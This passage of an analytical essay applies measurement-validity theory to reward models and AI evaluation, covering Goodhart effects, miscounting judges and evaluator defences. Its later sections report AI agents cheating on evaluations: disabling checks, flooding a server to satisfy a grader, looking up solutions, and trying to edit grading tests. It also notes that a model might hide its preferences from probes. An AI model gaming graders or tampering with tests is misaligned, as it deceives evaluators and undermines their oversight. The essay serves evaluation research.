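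Consistency checks can also miss a fault. One annotator may always understand "helpful" as informative, while another always understands it as emotionally supportive. Each would repeat their own ratings on a retest, but they would be measuring different constructs.

The transfer may be slow partly because researchers who build reward models and those who build evaluation metrics seldom read one another's work. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, found that fewer than 10 percent of the papers each group cited came from the other. On a hard reward-model test of judging English-to-Chinese translations, a small three-year-old metric chose the better translation 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o, though it did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. The test's designers had not tried any translation metric as a baseline.

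### Why the extra vocabulary is useful

The best argument for the framework is that developers have to say what a score is meant to measure and then work out whether the score measures something irrelevant or leaves something out, because the two problems need different fixes.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise. Teams of three AI agents planned a trip, and the researcher gave one agent in each team a false destination. A judge flagged any statement that contradicted the true facts. When every agent could see its teammates' outputs, the average share of facts flagged per output rose from 0.289 to 0.554, which made it look as if the false destination had spread through the team.

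However, the agents were mostly reporting that a teammate had named the wrong city. Rodrigues had three judges from different companies separate errors an output asserted from errors it attributed to someone else. Asserted errors changed by only −0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to just above 0. When the same three judges counted every mention of an error, they found an increase of 0.20. A larger panel would not have helped, because the judge was asked to count the wrong thing. No human has yet checked the new labels, and some later tests with other judging rules found small increases in asserted errors.

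If a developer had used the original score as a reward, training would have discouraged agents from pointing out one another's mistakes, which is a form of construct-irrelevant difficulty. Fixing the score requires changing what counts as an error, and checking more facts about the trip would not have helped.

AI researchers could reply that they already understood both faults. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that optimising a proxy based on only some of the relevant features can, under certain conditions, make the true reward arbitrarily low. Validity theorists would call this omission underrepresentation. Here the framework contributes a method of diagnosis more than a new discovery. Formal work on reward hacking usually takes the true reward as given, while validity theory requires people to argue for their account of it. Wallach and colleagues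 add that a written definition lets people who can't read the code join that argument.

### The score doesn't reveal the motive

A model might return memorised answers because training happened to reinforce the habit, or because it has worked out what the grader checks. Both are construct-irrelevant easiness and could earn the same reward. But the two models may behave very differently under a new grader, and the measurement terms don't help predict how.

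Some evaluators deliberately disregard a model's motive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains in *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* that an unintended solution undermines a measurement whether or not the model understood that it was breaking the rules. This is reasonable if the only question is what the score means.

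A defender of the framework can also treat motive as a construct and try to measure it, as with the grader gap, but the usual doubts about validity then apply to the new measure. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure extensively before the results were reliable, so a gap of zero in an unfamiliar model might mean that the procedure had failed. They also warn that a future model might recognise the attempt to change its beliefs and suppress the behaviour that would reveal its preferences.

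### Training changes the test-takers

Reliability, correlations and shares of variance describe a particular population. A school can usually assume that next year's pupils will resemble this year's, but training is meant to change the policy whose outputs the grader scores.

A score can mislead even in a fixed population if large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, selecting high scores has only a weak Goodhart effect. But if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the top scorers, higher scores go with *lower* values of the goal.

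The rare phrase that added 40 points to an output's score produces a similar reversal. Outputs that score 20 points above average are about 12 points above average in quality. Those that score at least 40 points above average are only about 6 points above average in quality, because nearly all of them scored that high due to the phrase. A developer who extrapolated from ordinary outputs would have expected their quality to be at least 24 points above average.

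Validity theory answers part of this objection well. Messick tied validity to the respondents and the setting, so evidence from an untrained model was never enough to justify conclusions about the trained one. Developers should collect new evidence as training proceeds. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about the usual training dashboard, which shows the reward and how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Neither curve reveals falling quality, so developers need a separate evaluation.

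But repeated checks measure only the current policy, so they may give little warning of a shortcut that it has barely begun to use. *Correlated Proxies* recommends keeping the trained policy similar to the original one, which makes the earlier evidence more relevant but also limits how much the policy can improve.

### When an agent interferes with the grading

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe CAISI's search for cheating in records of its own tests. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". Cheating includes solution contamination, which means finding the answer where it shouldn't be available, and grader gaming, which means satisfying the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

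| Test | What some agents did | Kind of cheating | Share of records, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed a server by flooding it instead of using the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

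The records cover models from 2025 and earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones. They also count only successful cheating, and NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that attempts were much more common.

These cases still fit the measurement terms fairly well. An agent that finds a solution online is like a pupil who already knows the reading passage. The agent that flooded the server produced the effect the grader checked for and received credit it didn't deserve. Both are cases of construct-irrelevant easiness.

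Some agents also tried to edit the tests that would grade their repairs. They failed because the scoring system restores the test files before grading. If they had succeeded, the score would have come from the edit rather than from testing the repair. The equation X = Q + G + e assumes that a test-taker produces some work and that a separate procedure scores it. Once the test-taker can set the score, it need not depend on the work, and better questions or criteria would make no difference. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who changes her pupils' marks.

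An agent that only reads the grading code is a less extreme case, because its score still depends on its work. But it can write a program that handles only the tested cases, like the "compiler" that was a table of memorised answers. This is a practical concern, because according to NIST, the evaluator METR has seen models gain access to an answer used to check their work.

Reward hacking is a broader term than construct-irrelevant variance because it can include tampering with the reward process, which Skalse and colleagues count as a special case. In their survey, Wang and colleagues arrange reward hacking in four levels, from exploiting surface features such as length to interfering with tests, logs and tools.

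Even so, the concept of validity explains why tampering matters, and CAISI's definition of cheating depends on it. CAISI also notes that loopholes penalise models that respect the intent of a task. If one model uses a loophole and an equally skilled one doesn't, their scores differ systematically for a reason unrelated to the skill, which is ordinary construct-irrelevant variance in a comparison of models.

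The remedy, however, comes more from security than from test design. Evaluators have to restrict what agents can reach and restore any files the agents might have changed. They can also examine how an agent got its score, much as Messick recommended studying the processes behind pupils' answers. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI used language models to search its records for cheating, because it had too many for people to read. These models are graders too, so evaluators need to protect them from the agents and check them for errors.
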